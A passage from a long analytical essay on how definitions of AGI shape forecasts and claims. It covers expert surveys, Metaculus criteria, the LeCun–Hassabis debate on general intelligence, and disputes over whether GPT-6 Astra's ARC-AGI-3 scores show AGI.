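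The drawback is that 2073 doesn't correspond to any question respondents were asked. If they misread one of the two wordings, averaging the results keeps half of the error. Publishing both dates would be better if readers repeated both, but in Adamczewski's small count, most didn't.

### Splitting a gap in two

AI Impacts fielded its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the new dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which completes the series:

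| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap is now the smallest of the four, but the researchers who ran the survey still could not explain it, according to Portfolio. The year 2019 has no comparable row because that year's follow-up survey used a reworded definition of HLMI, as AI Impacts notes in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

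Because AI Impacts asked researchers both questions in each survey, the table can be used to work out how much of the gap between two forecasts comes from the event asked about and how much from a change in what researchers believe. This is rarely possible with AI forecasts. Suppose one newspaper reports that researchers expect human-level AI in 2164, using the labour question from the 2022 survey, and another reports 2042, using the HLMI question from the 2024 survey. Their dates are 122 years apart.

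In 2022, researchers gave 2164 as the date for automating all occupations and 2060 for all tasks, so changing the event in the question moved the date by 104 years. In the later survey, the date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2042, so changed beliefs account for 18 years.

We can also do the calculation in the other order. Between 2022 and 2024, the date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2098, so a change in belief accounts for 66 years. Switching the event in 2024 moves the date from 2098 to 2042, which accounts for the other 56.

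Both orders add up to 122 years, and neither is more correct. The event therefore accounts for 56 to 104 years, and belief for 18 to 66. The 48-year width of each range is due to both together, because researchers changed their minds much more about occupations than about tasks. Splitting the 48 years equally would be a convention, and would give 80 years for the event and 42 for belief.

The label "event" also covers the order of the questions, the assumption about disruption and any misreading, since all of these came with the definition. "Belief" includes changes in who took part. In 2022 AI Impacts invited people who had published at two conferences, and later it drew on six venues. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the added venues held similar opinions, so the wider pool probably accounts for only a small part of the change.

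### Other forecasters, other events

Nobody can do the same calculation for most of the dates people compare in public, because each group of forecasters answered only its own question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-run questions. The median date for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

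Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Their overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, some time after 2050, so "Experts expect AGI by 2050" puts the date a little too early.

AGI also counts as having arrived only when most of the panel agree that it has. The institute had trouble with this kind of question in an earlier round, when panelists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a plain probability, but changed the wording after critics objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The expected share can differ from the probability. Someone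 who was sure that progress would fall between two scenarios, and that 23% of the panel would call it rapid, would answer 23% while giving the rapid scenario itself no chance.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, uses lists of tests instead of a panel's verdict. For its question on "weakly general AI", a single system has to:

- pass a typed Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal
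- resolve ambiguous pronouns
- do well on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam
- learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play

The "first general AI system" question requires a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound. The system must also answer exam questions in many subjects, solve interview-style programming problems, and assemble a model Ferrari with robot hands. In late July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general system.

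Because the criteria are tight, part of the 2028 date must reflect doubts about whether anyone will bother to run a Loebner-style test or wait for a system to finish Montezuma's Revenge. But fixed criteria make changes in the forecast easier to interpret. Grace and colleagues record a Metaculus median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. If the criteria stayed the same, the fall must come from a change in what forecasters believed or in who was forecasting.

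The AI Futures Project used the name HLMI for yet another event. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group defines it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and reports that participants in its previous survey gave a median of 2030. Put together, the recent dates are:

| Who answered | Event | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Weakly general AI (four tests) | August 2028 |
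| AI Futures Project survey for 2025 | Better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general AI system (harder tests and a robot) | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2098 |

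The 2042 and 2050 rows break the pattern of later dates for harder events. The Forecasting Research Institute left out physical work, which should make its AGI easier to reach than HLMI, and its condition rules out every date after 2100. Its experts also answered more than a year later, when most other forecasts had moved earlier, yet they gave a later date than AI Impacts' researchers. Perhaps the panel is more sceptical, or expects to be slow to agree that AGI exists. The word "occupation" may also make people think of later dates here, as it seems to in the AI Impacts surveys. To find out, someone would have to put both questions to both groups.

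Some researchers say AGI already exists when a survey sets a low bar for it. In October 2026, 22.3% of 103 researchers in a Cybernews poll said so, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person.

### Who answers

Although AI Impacts assigned its questions at random, neither of its dates need represent AI researchers in general.

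*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025; first published in 2016) reports an early survey that had this problem. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people, including the hundred most-cited AI researchers and participants at AGI conferences, and 170 answered. To count as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a system needed only to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 among the AGI conference group and 2050 among the most-cited researchers. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that people who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would be less inclined to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to answer what he considered a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom then pressed some nonrespondents but got only three more answers,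 too few to correct for nonresponse bias.

AI Impacts invites people because they have published at particular venues, regardless of their views on AGI, which avoids the worst of this problem. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. But comparing groups can't show whether people with strong views on AI were more likely to answer within each group. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the fourth survey and heard back from about 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws from. The heads of these companies say they expect faster progress than academics do. If their researchers do too, the survey's dates are somewhat too late. Missing skeptics like Hubert Dreyfus would instead make the dates too early.

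In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America, so a different mix of respondents would move the date even if no one changed their mind. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

### Several dates instead of one

The RAND review concludes that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions when they use the same definition. The split of the 122-year gap is consistent with that, since belief accounted for some of the gap in either order of calculation.

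Sarma and colleagues put more weight on the direction in which forecasts have moved than on the dates themselves. They note that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all shifted towards earlier arrival, for several definitions, and argue that agreement between independent methods makes the shift more credible. But the methods are not fully independent. Metaculus users read the surveys, survey respondents read the news about Metaculus, and forecasters of all kinds tried the same chatbots in 2023. The shift probably does show that informed people changed their minds, but it is weaker evidence that they were right to than it would be if the three methods were independent.

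They advise tracking several indicators at once instead of looking for one definitive measure. They suggest the length of task that AI can complete, scores on tests that developers have not seen, and researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them. They also want governments to decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research.

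This would solve much of the wording problem. Carla and Dev, whose AGI dates were 29 years apart, would have seen at once that they agreed about every event. Some problems would remain, because "more than half of AI research" needs a definition as much as "every task" does. Somebody would also have to decide what to do when the indicators conflict, and a government that wants a single trigger will still have to argue about a threshold.

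Narrower questions make it easier to compare what different groups believe. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on METR's software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' was 2028 and the general public's was 2037. All three groups answered the same question, so the nine-year gap between the superforecasters and the public cannot come from different definitions of AGI, though some members of the public may not have known what METR's tasks involve.

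## LeCun and Hassabis on whether intelligence can be general

Survey respondents can't ask each other what they took "every task" to mean, but Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis could question each other's definitions because they argued in public. LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and in December 2025 he was about to leave Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist. He said on a podcast that month that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

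### The exchange

According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun complained that people say "general" when they mean "human-level", although human intelligence is highly specialised. In an earlier talk, reported by Columbia Engineering, he suggested that people overlook this because they can only think of problems that a human mind can imagine. Both a narrow mind and a broad one would therefore feel general to their owners, so the feeling is not evidence either way.

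LeCun's main example was chess, which humans play badly by a computer's standards because they can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. He thought LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

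LeCun then answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and the chess example supports this. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that the champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Hassabis had already granted that Carlsen doesn't play optimally, and both sides know that a good computer would beat him.

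### Counting what a brain can do

LeCun also makes a mathematical argument. About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain. Suppose each fibre carries a 1 or a 0, and a visual task means answering a yes-or-no question about the resulting pattern, such as whether it shows a cat. With n fibres, there are 2^n patterns. A task assigns a yes or a no to each pattern, so there are 2^(2^n) possible tasks.

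| Fibres (n) | Patterns (2^n) | Possible yes-or-no tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^301,030 | 2 to the power of 10^301,030 |

Now suppose that B bits are enough to describe everything about a brain that affects its answers. Brains with the same description give the same answers, so there are at most 2^B ways of answering. The share of tasks that any brain could do is then at most:

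2^B / 2^(2^n) = 2^(B − 2^n)

If a brain has 100 trillion connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, B is about 3.2 × 10^15. That would be too few bits to cover every task with even 52 fibres, and with a million fibres the share of tasks the brain could cover is practically zero. Learning doesn't increase that share, because the 2^B includes every state that learning could put the brain in.

The arithmetic is right, but even a computer made from all the matter in the observable universe could manage only a tiny share of these tasks. Almost all of them are patternless lists of yeses and noes that nobody would want to work through. The human share would be tiny whether people could learn nearly every useful skill or only a few, so we can learn little from it about how specialised people are in any sense that matters for AI.

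### What more memory changes

Hassabis made his claim about systems with unlimited resources. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows fixed rules and never runs out of memory. Hassabis holds that human brains, and the large models behind today's chatbots, are approximately Turing machines that can run any program. In theory, such a system can learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

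This covers every task in LeCun's count, because a machine can compute each one by storing the right answer to every pattern, which takes 2^n bits. Hassabis is therefore right that some finite amount of memory is enough for any given task. LeCun is also right that any fixed amount of memory is too small for nearly all tasks with many inputs.

For some tasks, however, the condition "given enough time, memory and data" is very hard to meet. The table of answers for a patternless task with 60 inputs would fill about 144 petabytes. A learner that saw a million input combinations a second would need some 36,500 years to see them all, and it couldn't skip any, because it couldn't use the answers it had seen to predict the rest.

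Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove this last point by counting. In their example, an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. It is observed to turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0, but about 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and they divide equally among the nineteen possible answers for 0. One of them, which takes the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19, turns 0 into 9. A learner that considers all rules equally likely can do no better than chance on new inputs. To do better, it has to start out favouring some rules over others.

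Results of this type are called "no free lunch" theorems, and both sides accept them. Hassabis conceded that any practical system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and conclude that truly general AI isn't feasible. Their conclusion follows if "general" means doing well on every possible rule, including the patternless ones, but an AI could be very broad without meeting that standard.

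Ebtekar and colleagues describe Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner with a much weaker kind of specialisation. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Its predictions are at most a constant worse than those of any computable method. No computer can run it exactly, and the constant becomes large when the other method is specialised and has useful background knowledge. Hassabis could cite the breadth of this learner in support of his view, and LeCun could cite the size of the constant.

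### Universal intelligence

The term that Hassabis accused LeCun of misapplying has an exact definition. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, developed it with Marcus Hutter, one of Ebtekar's co-authors. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a score:

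Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
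- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.
- Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards.

In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, that policy wins only 18% of rounds, while always guessing two wins 81%. An agent that notices the bias and switches will do well in both versions, so it scores higher than an agent that always guesses one.

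The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit needed to describe the environment, so simple environments count most. If one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 13, the first gets eight times the weight. If the first weight is set to 1, an agent that earns 0.4 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other totals 0.4. It beats an agent that earns 0.2 in the simpler environment and a perfect 1 in the other, which totals 0.325. This preference for short programs, which Solomonoff induction shares, keeps patternless environments from dominating the total.

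Nobody can calculate the full score, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the definition is purely theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest score. Since the score is a matter of degree, it sets no threshold above which a human or machine would count as "universal".

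Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they confuse the two ideas. They say that humans have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to learn every computable task. This clears LeCun of not knowing the difference, but his counting argument still refutes a claim that Hassabis didn't make. The two sides' answers depend on what "general" means:

| Possible meaning of "general" | Are humans general? LeCun and his co-authors | Are humans general? Hassabis |
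|---|---|---|
| Able to do nearly every possible task with a brain of fixed size | No | No |
| Able to learn anything computable, with unlimited time, memory and data | Doubtful, and beside the point | Yes, approximately |
| Able to learn a wide range of skills that matter to people | Yes | Yes |

### Without the word "general"

If LeCun and Hassabis followed Chalmers and stopped using the word "general", most of the original argument would disappear. They could agree that a person can learn many things and that no finite system is best at everything. LeCun expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, though he dislikes the term AGI.

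One disagreement about humans might remain. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt very well to the kinds of tasks they evolved to handle and poorly to many others. Hassabis is more impressed by how far people have gone beyond hunting and gathering. Settling this would require a list of tasks with no precedent in human evolution, chosen without regard to whether people are good at them. Chess and aircraft design come to mind because people took them up, and people rarely think of the tasks they can't do.

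The larger disagreements are about what developers should aim for and which methods will work. By Chalmers's rough test, these are separate from the original dispute, because LeCun and Hassabis could agree on the best design for an AI and still argue over whether to call human intelligence "general".

Goldfeder and colleagues would not call this mere semantics. They argue that the words a field uses for its ultimate goal affect what its researchers try to build, and that the belief that humans are general has led some researchers to try to imitate people. This is a good reason to choose the word carefully, although researchers could also avoid the problem by describing the system they want.

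### One broad system or many specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform humans at any task they can do, and learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how fast it acquires new skills. They reject most definitions of AGI as infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess. They criticize Hassabis's definition, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can, because it is called general but covers only human abilities and leaves out physical ones.

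This goal is remarkably broad for a paper that favours specialisation. It includes everything humans can do and more, though the system only has to be able to learn these tasks, not do them all from the start. The measure also needs a list of tasks, since a system might learn languages quickly and carpentry slowly. The paper leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful, so the difficulty of choosing what to test remains.

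The case for specialized AIs rests partly on AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which was far more accurate than earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one AI could predict protein shapes and fold laundry as well as two specialized AIs could. They note that training a model on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for the model's capacity. Which effect is larger has to be tested for each set of tasks and can't be derived from the no-free-lunch theorems.

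They also accept that a broad system might match the specialists if it divided itself into specialised parts, as some large models do by sending each input to a subset of their components. This makes their thesis harder to test, because if a single model beat every specialist, they could say that it had specialised internally, much as Modis could explain a failed forecast of a ceiling by adding a new S-curve. A developer deciding whether to build one model or fifty would still want to know which works better.

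Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, also denies that general intelligence exists, but for a different reason. She argues in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that different problems require different abilities, which can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. She expects similar trade-offs in machines.

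This is more informative than counting functions, because it concerns abilities that people want. It also creates a problem for SAI, because if fast learning weakens planning, a measure based on learning speed might rank a toddler above an adult who can run a hospital. Legg and Hutter also asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and noted that the answer depends on how much time the child has to learn.

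Trade-offs between abilities are compatible with the finding that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, which many psychologists attribute to a common factor. Some people may be better at everything than their peers even if every brain has to trade learning speed against stability. A trade-off within one brain also doesn't have to limit an AI company, which could combine a fast learner with a separate planner. Gopnik's view would gain support if developers kept finding that improving one ability made another worse, even in larger systems.

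### Which kind of system will work

LeCun's most practical disagreement with much of the industry concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he told a Paris audience in September 2026 that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He prefers world models, which learn a compact representation of a situation and predict how it will change, so a system can try out actions before taking them. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI.

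One of LeCun's arguments against LLMs is that their errors accumulate. If each piece of text has a probability e of going wrong, the probability that n pieces are all correct is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 pieces and about 0.005% for 10,000. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, and it predicts failure only if the model can't recover from an error. In the CRUX experiment, the agents that spent six days on machine-learning research repaired their own broken computing environments, so they can recover from at least some errors. They also tended to stick with a poor research plan, which is closer to the weakness LeCun describes.

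Hassabis may be closer to LeCun on this point than their exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that both men had said LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. According to The Decoder, however, Hassabis's co-founder Legg said in December 2025 that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. On the podcast, LeCun called people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional".

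## Whether artificial general intelligence has already arrived

While LeCun was dismissing people who expected AGI within a year or two, four professors at the University of California San Diego were preparing a commentary arguing that it already existed. *Nature* published it in February 2026. The idea reached a much larger audience on 3 September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived.

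AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". But when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual idea, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI.

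A similar dispute arose in 2023, when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Aguilera Briones notes that people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence. Much of the 2026 dispute is also about what counts as AGI, though some of it concerns how well the models perform outside tests.

### Judging machines by what they do

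Johnson, in the university's account of the *Nature* commentary, explains that Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks define general intelligence by breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- adequate conversation and basic literacy
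- olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields
- revolutionary scientific discoveries

They hold that leading language models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require machines to reach the third, because few humans do. They also don't require perfection, a body or a human-like design.

Chen and his co-authors accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. But Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them arguing that people can recognise clear cases without one. Humans, for example, have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, and the four professors want to treat machines the same way.

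Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous. Daniel Story noticed that the commentary defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later calls it anthropocentric to require abilities that involve a body. It's odd to define AGI by comparison with humans and then object to a requirement because it's based on humans. Chen and his co-authors could answer that moving a limb isn't a cognitive task, but then they need a rule for deciding which tasks are cognitive.

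Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. A machine could pass a typed test by looking up its replies in a table that listed everything a judge could type, with a sensible reply to each entry, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because with 30 symbols and messages of 300 characters it would need 30^300 entries, or about 10^443, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10^80 atoms. A real system that answers well must therefore use a more compact method than looking up replies. Maudlin replied that the table's size doesn't matter, because the example shows that good answers alone don't make something intelligent. He is right about the concept, but because the table is impossible, good answers are still fairly strong evidence of intelligence in practice.

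Vannacci (2026) argued in a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, that people and language models aren't comparable. He thinks intelligence is the only explanation we have for human behaviour. We know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text, and he thinks this mechanism explains what they do without any need for intelligence. But if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, people would still be intelligent, so explaining a mechanism doesn't seem to rule out intelligence. Engineers can also know how they trained a model without knowing how it solves a particular problem, and Bergen says that researchers don't understand why their methods worked.

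*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the commentary's claim to functionalism, a theory that identifies a mental state by what it does instead of what it is made of. Philosophers have argued about functionalism for decades, and higher test scores won't settle the debate. But Maudlin and Chen could disagree about functionalism and still make the same predictions about what a model will do.

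### How well the abilities hold up

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the commentary confuses success on well-known tasks with the ability to cope with unfamiliar ones. Like Kapoor and colleagues, they warn that training for benchmarks can inflate the scores. They also discount the Turing test. In a San Diego study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. Marcus and his colleagues reply that much simpler programs have also fooled judges by using conversational tricks.

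Their best evidence comes from a comparison of how people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. This is a difference in behaviour, so it should also matter to anyone who judges by behaviour. Researchers can repeat the comparison with newer models.

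The economic evidence is weaker. Marcus and his co-authors cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow gains even from very capable AI. The argument is also awkward for Marcus and his co-authors to make, because they complain in the same essay that others have redefined AGI in economic terms.

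Marcus and his co-authors are right that the meaning of artificial general intelligence has changed, but the term never had a stable definition with a clear pass mark. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, and Shane Legg independently suggested it a few years later to name machines with general abilities, according to Huxiu. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the definition then narrowed. It once covered any task a person could do, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robots lagged behind, many researchers limited it to tasks at a computer, and later to those with economic value. Marcus and his co-authors appeal to Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition, but it sets no threshold, so they can't use it to show that a machine has fallen short.

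If the two sides stopped using the term "AGI", they would agree on quite a lot. Chen and his co-authors concede that language models rarely act unless a user gives them a task, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which only had to answer questions. Marcus and his co-authors count the lack of persistent goals against AGI, so here the two sides disagree about what AGI requires, not about the models. But Marcus and his co-authors also expect models to fail more often than people in unfamiliar situations. That disagreement is about the models themselves, and who is right can change with each new one.

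### What each definition measures

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, a scheme that grades AI by both performance and breadth. A general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Above "No AI", the levels are Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. An Emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, while a Competent one at least matches the median skilled adult. Expert and Virtuoso systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles. Competent corresponds roughly to what most people mean by AGI. Scientific American reported in 2024 that ChatGPT and Gemini had reached only Emerging.

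The scheme doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many a system must do to count as general. Suppose an AI outperforms 95% of skilled adults at 60 out of 100 tasks, but only 20% of them at the other 40. If a system's rating is the highest level it reaches on more than half of the tasks, this AI is an Expert AGI. If the threshold is three-quarters of the tasks, the same AI is only Emerging.

Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors took their unit from psychology instead. Their October 2025 paper, *A Definition of AGI*, uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human cognition into broad abilities that psychologists can test separately. They defined AGI as matching a well-educated adult across ten such abilities, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-5 got the following scores:

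| Ability | Score (maximum 10%) |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 10% |
| Mathematics | 10% |
| General knowledge | 9% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7% |
| Auditory processing | 6% |
| Visual processing | 4% |
| Working memory | 4% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% |
| Speed | 3% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% |
| **Total** | **57%** |

The total can hide a serious weakness. A model with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, yet it couldn't remember on Tuesday what a colleague had taught it on Monday. Hassabis also named memory and continual learning among the problems researchers still had to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Requiring 100% prevents a model from making up for poor memory with excellent maths. But a deaf professor would also fall short of 100%, and Chen and his co-authors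 could fairly question whether a machine should have to hear to qualify.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Most people would notice such systems, but the definition doesn't specify how to measure "most". If AI outperformed people in jobs that make up 30% of working hours and 55% of wages, it would outperform them at most work measured by wages, but not by hours. AI can also change which work is valuable. If it makes translation almost free, translation loses most of its economic value, and the remaining valuable work consists increasingly of things AI can't do. Some forecasters avoid this problem by asking about jobs as they were in 2025.

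Astra's published results don't show whether it meets the charter's definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that it scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with many steps. Neither score measures how much of the economy's work Astra can do. OpenAI's GDPval test comes closer to the definition because it compares AI with professionals on tasks from their jobs, but OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Even a very high GDPval score wouldn't show that Astra can do work that takes months or depends on other people.

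François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, measures how efficiently a system learns. Suppose two students speak Portuguese equally well, but one needed 300 hours of lessons and the other 3,000. They would get the same grade on an exam, but Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent, unless she already spoke Spanish. He considers what a system already knew and how much practice it had.

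Chen and his co-authors reject Chollet's definition of intelligence as speed of learning. Language models need far more data than children do, but Chen and his co-authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but by Chollet's definition the one who learned faster is more intelligent. Data about how children and models learn can't settle which definition is better.

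### Astra's two scores

In Chollet's first ARC test, released in 2019, the system saw a few examples of how patterns of coloured squares changed and had to apply the same rule to a new pattern. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses simple turn-based games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all the games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

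Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

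| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. With the effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness than it did at maximum effort in the standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result for its previous model. The makers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for AI agents, say their own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 99.95%, though they ran that test themselves.

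Both scores are accurate, and which one to use depends on the question. Someone comparing models from different companies needs the score from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the previous model's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is about an eightfold improvement instead of thirteenfold. Someone deciding whether to buy Astra will care more about how it performs with the memory features OpenAI supplies. One reason to allow these features is that people also remember what they just tried. But ARC Prize expects a future AGI to cope with the standard harness, where the model has to select what to remember without help.

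Whether Astra learns more efficiently than people also depends on whether efficiency is measured in moves or money. In OpenAI's set-up at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while the human testers' session pay came to about $12.78 per game they attempted. For Astra's cost per game to be that low, the test would need nearly 1,500 games, and it has far fewer.

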